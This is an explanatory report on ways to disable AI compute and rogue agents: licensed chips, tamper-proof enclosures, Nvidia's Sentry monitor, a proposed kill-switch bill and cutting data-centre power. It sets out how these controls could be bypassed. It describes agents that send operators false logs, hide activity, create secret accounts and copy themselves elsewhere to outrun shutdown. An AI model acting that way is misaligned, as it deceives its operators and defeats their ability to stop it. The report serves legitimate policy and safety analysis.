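The design's weakness is that it relies on a single check. An owner who bypasses that check can use the whole chip. A bypass that exploits a software flaw or uses the manufacturer's stolen signing key would work on every chip with that firmware. An owner could also attack the chip physically, for example by disturbing its voltage during the check.

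Manufacturers designed today's protections mainly to keep one cloud customer's data safe from others, not to withstand a hostile owner. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) notes that the threat models of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks. Petrie argued that such attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That is a fair defence of the scheme as a stopgap, but it does not apply to software flaws, which an attacker can exploit again with almost no extra effort.

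### Ten thousand checks on one chip

The later design, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, replaces the single check with thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block works independently and controls some simple but essential part of the chip.

Each block first generates a nonce, a random 128-bit number. The chip passes the nonces from all its blocks to the owner, who forwards them to the authoriser (the regulator or group of states that decides who may use the chips). If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for each nonce with its private key. The owner loads the licences into the chip, and each block uses a public key built into its wiring to check that its licence is genuine and matches its nonce. If the licence passes, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance, which falls by one with every operation the block permits. When the allowance reaches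 zero, the block stops the part of the chip it controls.

That part might be a junction that sends data left if the first bit of the data's address is 0 and right if it is 1. If the junction stops, data no longer arrives where it should and the calculation fails. To use an unlicensed chip, an attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the parts those blocks control. The design is meant to reverse the usual situation in computer security, where defenders have to stop every attack and an attacker needs to succeed only once.

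Unlike the ProASIC3, the blocks also hold no secret key to extract, and an attacker who reads their public key still cannot forge a licence.

The circuits take up little space. Checking a signature needs about 9,000 logic gates of four transistors each, and the random number generator can have as few as 70 transistors. Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would contain 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

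A block might by chance generate a nonce for which the authoriser had already signed a licence, and the owner could then reuse that licence. To estimate the risk, the paper assumes a million chips that receive two licences per block per day for five years, which it calculates as 36 × 10^12 licences. The probability that a new nonce matches one of them is about 10^-25. The paper's footnote assumes 1,000 blocks per chip, which would give only 3.65 × 10^12 licences. The published total fits 10,000 blocks, the number the paper uses for the chip's area, but the risk is negligible with either number.

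The number of blocks matters more for running the system. With 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two renewals a day, the authoriser would have to sign about 230,000 licences a second. Each chip would send 160 kilobytes of nonces at every renewal. The paper's figure is about 10 kilobytes, which again is closer to what 1,000 blocks would produce. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs would send 16 gigabytes each time. Because the nonces look random, somebody could hide stolen data among them, and the paper acknowledges that isolated data centres may object to this.

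The research institute with a GPU server in a closed hall could manage this amount of data, since a server with eight GPUs would produce about 1.3 megabytes of nonces. An administrator could carry them out on a disk, send them to the authoriser from another computer and bring the licences back. But the server would have to stay on in the meantime, because if it lost power, the blocks would presumably generate new nonces and the licences would no longer match.

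Putting many blocks on a chip protects against physical attacks, because an attacker would have to alter thousands of separate circuits on every chip. It doesn't protect against a design mistake, which all 10,000 copies of a circuit would share. The paper therefore suggests mixing several types of block. Some could use a counter instead of random numbers, and others could use different encryption methods in case a quantum computer breaks the main one.

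One variant uses no cryptography. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each month the block selects 50 of them at random for the licence to supply. Over five years, about 100 licences reveal at most 5,000 bits, so an owner who recorded them all would know about half the bits in any new request and have to guess the other 25. With a one-second delay between attempts, trying all 2^25 (about 34 million) combinations would take about a year. This assumes that the requested bits stay the same after a wrong guess. If the block selected a new set each time, some sets would consist mostly of bits the owner knew, and the average wait would fall to about three weeks (1 ÷ 0.75^50 ≈ 1.8 million attempts).

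Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is a tight budget once designers add the kind of defences used in payment cards. The main type of block has no secret keys, so it would not need the defences that hide them, but it would still need circuits to detect interference with its voltage. Space is unlikely to be the deciding problem, because even if each block grew to 200,000 transistors, 10,000 blocks would use only 2.5 per cent of an H100's transistors.

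Reliability could be a bigger problem, because a broken block has the same effect as an expired licence. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year, about 1 per cent of chips would lose a block every year.

### How quickly a refusal takes effect

Suppose the authoriser renews a data centre's licences every Monday, with an allowance that lasts seven days at full speed. An hour after one renewal, it finds out that the owner has broken the rules. It cannot take back the new licences, so if the chips run at full speed, they will keep working until the following Monday.

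The owner can postpone the shutdown by running the chip more slowly, because the allowance counts operations and not time. An allowance that lasts seven days at full speed lasts 14 days at half speed, and could last 168 days if the chip runs at full speed for only one hour a day. The owner gets no extra computing this way. The limit is therefore probably good enough for a regulator who wants to stop a large training run, but it is less useful against somebody who needs only an hour of computing at a critical moment.

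A power cut erases any remaining allowance, because each block starts from zero when the chip is switched on. After a brief power failure, even a data centre that had done nothing wrong and had six days of allowance left would need new licences for every block before it could work again. The firmware design has the same drawback. To keep the allowance through a power cut, a chip would need memory that it can rewrite but its owner cannot.

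The authoriser has to choose how much work each licence allows:

| Allowance at full speed | Time until the chip stops at half speed | Renewals in five years at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 24 hours | 3,650 |
| 7 days | 14 days | About 260 |
| 30 days | 60 days | About 60 |

Short licences stop a misused chip sooner but leave honest owners less time if the licence service fails. With 12-hour licences, a cyberattack that disabled the service for a day would stop every chip running at full speed. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends licences that last for days, and emergency delivery routes such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. Longer licences do not help if the power and the licence service fail together, as they might in a natural disaster, because the power cut erases any unused allowance.

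Owners might also save up licences in case the authoriser later refuses to issue more. For the firmware design, Petrie suggests requiring chips to prove they have used their old licences before they get new ones. A nonce makes it harder to store licences, but an owner could still build up a large allowance if the authoriser signed more licences than the chip needed.

### Stolen, destroyed and misused keys

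Anyone who stole the authoriser's private key could issue unlimited licences. The authoriser could not respond by changing the key, because the matching public key is wired into every chip. In the firmware design, the manufacturer could replace the public key with an update, but owners using forged licences would have no reason to install it. Giving each batch of chips a different key would limit the damage to one batch.

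Destroying the key would be worse for legitimate owners. If an attacker erased every copy, nobody could issue another licence, and all the chips that depended on the key would stop for good. Keeping encrypted copies in several places would help protect against this, although each copy gives a thief another target.

The authoriser could also misuse the key, for instance by refusing licences to a political opponent or to a company that competes with a favoured one. The chip checks only whether a licence is valid, so it would stop whether the refusal was justified or abusive. Petrie would not let chip manufacturers decide who gets a licence, because they might approve doubtful customers to avoid bad publicity. Manufacturers could still distribute licences that a regulator had signed.

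The usual proposal divides the power to license chips among several key holders. Suppose five governments each hold a key and a licence needs three signatures. A thief would have to steal three keys to issue a licence, and an attacker would have to destroy three to stop the chips. No single government could issue or block a licence.

Other signing rules change who has the advantage. If any one signature is enough, no government can shut down another's chips, but each can license whatever it likes and a thief needs only one key. If all five must sign, each government can stop every chip by refusing. Petrie and colleagues mention both arrangements, as well as majority approval, without choosing one. Nobody has built a system in which several parties must approve a training run, according to Ansari, and it is undecided what would happen if one of them did not respond.

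### A guarantee processor in a sealed box

Petrie and colleagues propose protecting the check differently, with flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure would contain the AI chip, its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions would pass through the guarantee processor, which could therefore monitor the AI chip's activity and block it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a circuit that wipes the secret keys and, optionally, blows fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. The design keeps this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

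A FlexHEG device could require a licence for everything it does or only for certain work, such as very large training runs. Requiring a licence for everything would make the device a remote off-switch. It could also report on its use without restricting it. For example, several devices could add up the calculations they performed and certify that a model took less than an agreed amount of computing to train, while keeping the details private.

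The guarantee processor could also block the AI chip unless the owner installed a firmware update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months. This would prevent owners from using an old, faulty version indefinitely, which the firmware design otherwise allows. But whoever signs the updates could then disable the chip by withholding them, even if the device needed no other licence.

To limit that power, Petrie and colleagues suggest a baseline ruleset, a list of uses that a chip would still allow after its licence expires. The chip might still work in a small cluster, or run models the authorities had approved as safe. This is less severe than a complete stop and more selective than RAND's 1 per cent. But the ruleset is hard to get right, because nobody could reliably force owners to fix a loophole later.

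An enclosure lets designers concentrate their defences in one place instead of spreading them across thousands of security blocks. Ansari points out that this again creates a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through another processor. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the guarantee processor also needs a reliable clock for rules that depend on time and a secure source of random numbers.

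The enclosure would have to let out the heat of a powerful GPU while keeping people out, and technicians could not open it for repairs. False alarms would be expensive because each would wipe a device's keys. A data centre with 100,000 enclosures would have almost three false alarms a day even if each enclosure gave only one in a hundred years.

Companies already sell tamper-resistant security modules, but these protect fairly simple chips. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls putting a full GPU in a tamper-resistant enclosure "substantially harder" and proposes a simpler chip that can only run finished models. Petrie and colleagues expect the earliest versions of FlexHEG to rely on locks, seals and cameras, with a modified network card acting as the guarantee processor for a whole server.

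### What engineers have built

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 ways of controlling AI hardware on a four-point scale. The top rating, "currently deployable", is for methods already in use or close to it. "Near-term" methods need engineering work but no new fundamental research. A method that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and for a "speculative" one there is no clear way to build it. None of the mechanisms for stopping chips got the top rating:

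| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disabling | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
| Checks of a chip's identity and licence | Near-term if based on existing commercial features, requires R&D if they must withstand hostile states |
| FlexHEG reports on how a chip has been used | Requires R&D |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

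Nobody had made a chip with Petrie's security blocks or a guarantee processor, so none had been tested against physical attacks. The ratings are based on one researcher's reading of published work, so they could leave out secret projects inside chip companies or governments.

A device from November 2026 is closer to a working prototype. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) placed a gate between the main processor and a small AI accelerator on an FPGA. Normally the processor starts each job by writing a list of settings into the accelerator, such as where to find the data and how large the matrices are. Here, a separate board first encrypts the whole list together with a sequence number. The gate checks the complete job and accepts it only if its number is higher than the last one. It then marks the job as used and passes it to the accelerator.

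In tests with a language model, the gate let through all 21,000 jobs that the board had approved and blocked all 14,700 that El-Hadedy had changed or sent again. It added about ten microseconds to each job. One pass through the model takes 210 jobs, so the gate delayed each pass by about two milliseconds.

If the board stopped approving jobs, the accelerator would soon run out of work, so the gate works like a deadman's switch with a separate licence for every job. However, El-Hadedy wanted to protect an accelerator from faulty or hostile software, not from its owner. The design assumes that only trusted people can reset or reconfigure the FPGA, and it excludes physical attacks. Someone with a smuggled device could reset it, reconfigure it or attack it physically. The experiment is good evidence that a chip can recognise valid permission quickly and reject old permission, but it does not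 show how to stop the person holding the chip from tampering with it.

According to Ansari, the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the mechanisms for licensed data-centre GPUs, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began in December 2026, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari expects that between about 2032 and 2036 governments will lose some of their power to impose such designs, as more countries learn to make advanced chips and developers get better at training models across many small sites.

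The four years of deployment are necessary because nobody can add security blocks to a finished chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip contained the blocks, the older chips would provide about 3.6 per cent of the total after four years (1 ÷ 2^4.8). But they would still work as well as before, and anyone with enough of them could train models outside the scheme. The longer development takes, the more of these older chips there will be.

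A firmware update could add a licence to some of the chips already sold, but only if their owners installed it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of permission to buy more chips. That might persuade a large cloud company, but a smuggler has no warranty to lose and would keep the old firmware.

### Foreign control

A chip that needs a foreign government's permission every week makes its owner dependent on that government. Ansari considers this a more serious obstacle to remote disabling than the technology. A few countries control the supply of advanced chips, and the United States has the most influence among them, so importing states would expect it to control the licences too. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which supporters of hardware controls often cite as a comparison, inspects nuclear sites with the consent of member states and cannot switch off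 their reactors.

Being open about the mechanism answers only part of the objection. CNAS argues that operating licences do not require secret monitoring or insecure back doors, which matters after the dispute over the H20. If the licensing system were published, Chinese engineers could study how the shutdown worked, but they would also know for certain that somebody abroad could use it.

Shared keys, baseline rules or a FlexHEG device that reports without blocking would reduce importing states' dependence on the United States, but each would also weaken the off-switch. If importing states could sign licences themselves, the United States could no longer stop their chips on its own, and the scheme would lose much of its value for enforcing American export controls. Shared signing would be better suited to a treaty, whose parties want to restrain one another.

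Petrie and colleagues accept that worldwide control over computing could invite abuse, and think such control very unlikely unless major states come to see AI as potentially as dangerous as nuclear technology. Their simple model suggests that states would keep to such an agreement if a state that broke away would have at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the resulting race, saw at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race, and valued victory at not much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

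A rough calculation gives a similar limit. If defeat and catastrophe both count as zero, breaking away is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, compared with 1 for staying. The result depends on what governments believe, so one that saw little danger in the race, or was confident of winning it, would have reason to leave.

Leaving would also be easier for countries that make their own advanced chips, because they could start producing chips without the licensing circuits and gradually replace the old ones. A country that imports all its chips would still need someone else's signature to keep them running.

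## Shutting down AI chips through their operators or power supply

AI chips that need a licence are still years away, but most AI processors run in data centres, where an operator can already stop a program, disconnect a server from the network or turn the machine off. None of this needs a special command in the processor, which works again as soon as somebody turns it back on. These methods suit an emergency in which an AI system is doing harm and its operators want to stop it, but they are much weaker against an owner who wants to keep the chips running.

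### Choosing where to intervene

Refineries and chemical plants have emergency systems that halt a process when conditions become dangerous. In *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis published by Georgetown University's CSET in November 2026, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji start by comparing these systems to ways of shutting down AI. They look for places to interrupt an AI system at every level, from the chips and the building to the software and the network connections through which the system acts.

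Each level has an "intervention owner", who has the technical means to carry out a shutdown and may not be the company that developed the model. For example, a cloud company can turn off a server, and a network company can block an internet address. Interventions at the same level can differ in scale. A network company could block one address or cut the connections between many, and a data-centre operator could disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader measures do more damage to people uninvolved in the incident.

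The right measure depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider may only need to block an address or restrict access to the model. An AI agent is a model that is connected to tools and works on its own. According to NVIDIA (2026), agents can work for hours, use files and the internet, and start further agents. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may take several broad measures at once.

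Before ordering a shutdown, officials have to find out where the activity is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to check that it worked. Suppose a harmful agent is running on one of 10,000 servers in a data centre. If officials know which server it is, the operator can turn that one off and leave the other 9,999 running. If they know only that it is somewhere in the data centre, they have to choose between stopping all 10,000 and letting the agent continue while they search.

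### Nvidia's Sentry

In September 2026, Nvidia announced Sentry, security software that monitors AI agents and isolates those that break their operator's rules. Mascellino (2026) reported the launch on 28 September in *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*. A day later, in *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue*, Lacsina called it a "kill switch", a term Nvidia had spent the previous year arguing against.

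Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a data processing unit (DPU). A DPU is a separate processor, with its own network interface, that takes over networking, storage and security work from a server's main processor. Nvidia recommends running the AI model on Vera Rubin systems, the agent's software and tools on Vera processors, and Sentry on BlueField-4, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达发布OpenShell参考架构，称可毫秒级阻止AI智能体越权* (2026).

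The DPU sits on the only path between the agent's server and the model. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes two main ways of monitoring the agent. The DOCA Tower gateway decrypts the agent's traffic and checks its requests against rules about which models, tools and data it may use. DOCA Argus reads the server's memory from outside to check the software the agent runs in.

Sentry combines the two kinds of information. For instance, it could refuse a request from an altered program even if the rules allow the approved version to make the same request. Additional AI models examine the agent's messages for gradual changes in behaviour. BlueField-4 also keeps tamper-evident records so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

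Nvidia put these functions on separate hardware because an agent that takes over a server could switch off monitoring software running there. Nvidia says on its BlueField product page that the product quarantines threats within milliseconds, even if the server is compromised. Cutting an agent off from its model is an effective way to stop it because the agent needs the model to decide what to do next.

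The milliseconds start when Sentry detects a problem. It can detect a request for a forbidden file immediately, but may take much longer to detect harmful use of a tool that the rules allow. Sentry also protects only the servers where an operator has installed it. If an agent has already copied itself to a computer elsewhere, isolating the original does not stop the copy.

Sentry therefore stops an AI agent without turning off any server or GPU. The GPUs running the model can keep processing requests from other agents, and an operator who wants to turn off a whole machine has to do that separately.

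Whoever administers the DPUs has this control. Nvidia's page on its DOCA software says that "platform teams" can manage thousands of DPUs with the same tools they use for their other equipment. In a company's own data centre, these teams are company staff, and on rented servers they probably work for the cloud provider. Customers still have to trust Nvidia's software and updates, as they do with GPU firmware, but Nvidia presents Sentry as a tool for operators and not as a way for Nvidia to send commands.

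Sentry is consistent with Nvidia's denial of kill switches during the H20 dispute, when it objected to controls that work without the owner's knowledge and consent. Nvidia wants Sentry to be beyond the agent's "reach and knowledge", but the owner buys it, installs it and sets the rules. Sentry therefore cannot control the owner. A smuggler can run GPUs without it, and an operator who approves of what an agent is doing can change the rules.

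### The AI Kill Switch Act

A company may have no quick way to stop its own AI system, or may refuse to use one. On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives to address both problems. The bill would apply to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It would cover companies that offer such a system to others online and that, with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

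The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after the bill became law to write the rules. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off all or selected users, and shut the system down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider milder measures too, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power or moving essential services to an older version.

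The secretary of homeland security could order a company to act after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind of covered incident is unintended behaviour by an AI system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. An AI system resisting a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend would also count, even if it had caused no harm. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

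A company that received an order would have to preserve its records and the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. It would have to warn users where feasible and confirm that it had complied. The department would check compliance by audit or inspection. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

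Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that earned $500 million a year from its system would owe a full year of those earnings after 25 days.

The bill places no requirements on chips or chip makers. A developer could comply using software, for instance by assigning a model to fewer servers. The bill would not help officials disable smuggled GPUs, and a developer could not use the required controls to stop copies of its model on other people's hardware.

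*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) argues that no law currently requires developers to keep a working off-switch. It cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported such a requirement. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compared the switch to a car's brakes and said that developers able to stop their agents "will ship faster".

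The press release also says that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because of their hacking abilities. By this account, the US government has already stopped AI models through the company that ran them, without a switch in any chip. This weakens the claim that the government has no way to act, but it supports the sponsors' argument for a clear procedure. Officials who adapt a law written for another purpose may lose time, and a company may have good grounds to challenge them.

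TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the problem of continuity, since a shutdown order could take away a service that many other businesses build on. The bill addresses this only partly, by telling the department to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure. Customers might still get little warning, and an appeal would not restore their service while the department considered it.

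The bill also fits poorly with the incident that prompted it. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that, days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had gone rogue during a security test and triggered a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agent reached another company's computers, but the agent used a model that OpenAI had not released, which would remain an obstacle to applying the bill.

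In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, the sponsors would have to introduce it again, but they would be in a stronger position, because House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November and will control the House in the new Congress.

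### Cutting the power

Electricity looks like an obvious last resort if a company cannot or will not act. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could currently cut it both quickly and legally. They treat a power cut as the last of six increasingly drastic responses to an AI system that has escaped human control:

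| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | The developer, or the company using the system | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its passwords | The developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other companies' hardware |
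| Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force a network disconnection | Network companies and the operator of a shared data centre | Officials miss a connection, or lack clear legal powers |
| Cut the grid connection | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

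Colgan and colleagues consider a moderately dangerous agent running on hardware that officials can identify. They leave aside the most extreme emergencies, in which officials might disregard legal obstacles. In their scenario, a medium-sized company licenses a model from its developer, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space in a data centre. The developer has no control over the adapted agent or the machines.

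Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and creates new accounts for itself. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. Meanwhile it sends its own company false logs, so the company sees nothing wrong. By the time outsiders discover the problem, the developer cannot shut the agent down and nobody has a complete list of the accounts to cancel.

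The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not apply to the company running this agent. A medium-sized company is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from one system, although Homeland Security could change that threshold. The model's developer might be large enough to receive an order, but it could stop only the copies it controls. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how to stop it.

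They identify five ways a power-cut order could fail, including the difficulty of finding the agent's hardware, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainty. The hardware is harder to find than a site where companies train large models, because running a finished model takes far less computing, so many smaller and less visible sites can do it. A server with eight GPUs draws roughly 10 kilowatts, which would not stand out among a utility's commercial customers.

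The legal difficulty begins when the data centre's operator refuses to act. Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is then through the courts, which takes time, and call a grid cut "at best a weak backstop". People may also disagree about whether the AI has escaped control. A capable system could encourage that disagreement by deceiving or threatening the people who would have to give the shutdown order. The failures in the table are therefore more likely to happen together than unrelated accidents would be.

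Backup power can keep a data centre running even when officials agree to cut off its electricity and know its address. Colgan and colleagues refer to two recent events in which on-site supplies powered data centres after they lost their grid connection. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* describes a fire that disabled a substation in Loudoun County, Virginia, in the summer of 2025. The county has a large concentration of data centres, and those that depended on the substation used backup power for several days.

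After cutting the grid connection, officials would also have to stop the backup generators or their fuel deliveries, which would require the operator's help or people at the site. But police already in the building could disconnect the servers directly, so a grid cut would add little.

Some new data centres will hardly depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that would use on-site power as their main supply. Some may not be built, since in July a New Mexico official rejected a gas pipeline for one of the largest planned off-grid sites. A smaller off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours that month and kept running on diesel generators. To stop such a site, a government would have to shut off two separate power systems, neither of which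 a utility controls.

Energy controls could still be useful alongside others. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *there may be powerful ai safety levers in the energy sector*, argues that they fail for partly different reasons from controls on models, companies and chips. For example, a smuggler who has defeated a chip's licence check still needs electricity. This is a good reason to prepare for a power cut in advance, with clear legal powers and a plan for the generators, although a cut would not be quick today.

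Cutting the power also cannot stop an agent that moves faster than the authorities. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that some agents seem able to transfer themselves rapidly to almost any device. If an agent needs an hour to set itself up elsewhere and officials need a day to find it and issue an order, it will always have left before the power is cut.

### When a chip-level switch would add something

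The usefulness of all these routes depends on whether the operator of the hardware cooperates and whether the authorities know where the hardware is:

| Operator cooperates | Location known | Available route |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The operator isolates the agent or turns off the server |
| Yes | No | The operator searches its machines and records, then turns off the right ones |
| No | Yes | A court order, network disconnection, power cut or seizure |
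| No | No | Only a mechanism already in the chip |

Where both conditions hold, existing controls may be enough, and they can be much faster than an expiring licence. An operator can turn off a server within minutes, while a chip that has just received a seven-day licence could keep working for a week or more. Even if an agent had taken over the operator's software, a technician could still unplug the server, so the chip would not need a special circuit.

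An operator willing to shut down an agent may not know which of its machines the agent is using. The company in the Brown scenario would presumably have stopped its agent weeks earlier if it had seen accurate logs. Separate monitoring hardware such as Sentry could help, because its records would be harder for the agent to falsify. A chip-level switch would help less, because whoever issues the licences would not know which chips to refuse.

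If the operator refuses to shut down its chips but their location is known, the outcome depends largely on the country they are in. American authorities can send police to a data centre in Virginia, though the legal process may be slow. They cannot do that in a country whose government supports the operator, and that government can also protect the site's electricity and network connections. Under a licensing system, American authorities could still refuse, from abroad, to renew the licences for that operator's chips.

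Officials could not shut down smuggled GPUs at an unknown address through their operator or power supply. They would have no cooperative company to order, and they would not know which utility account to suspend or which building to visit. An expiring licence could still stop the chips, unless the owner had bypassed the licence check.

Such a licence works best when the authorities object to whoever has the chips. But a rogue agent might be hiding on properly licensed chips that belong to companies that don't know it is there. Until somebody found it, the only way to stop it with licences would be to refuse renewals for every chip it might be using, including those that hospitals and power companies depend on.
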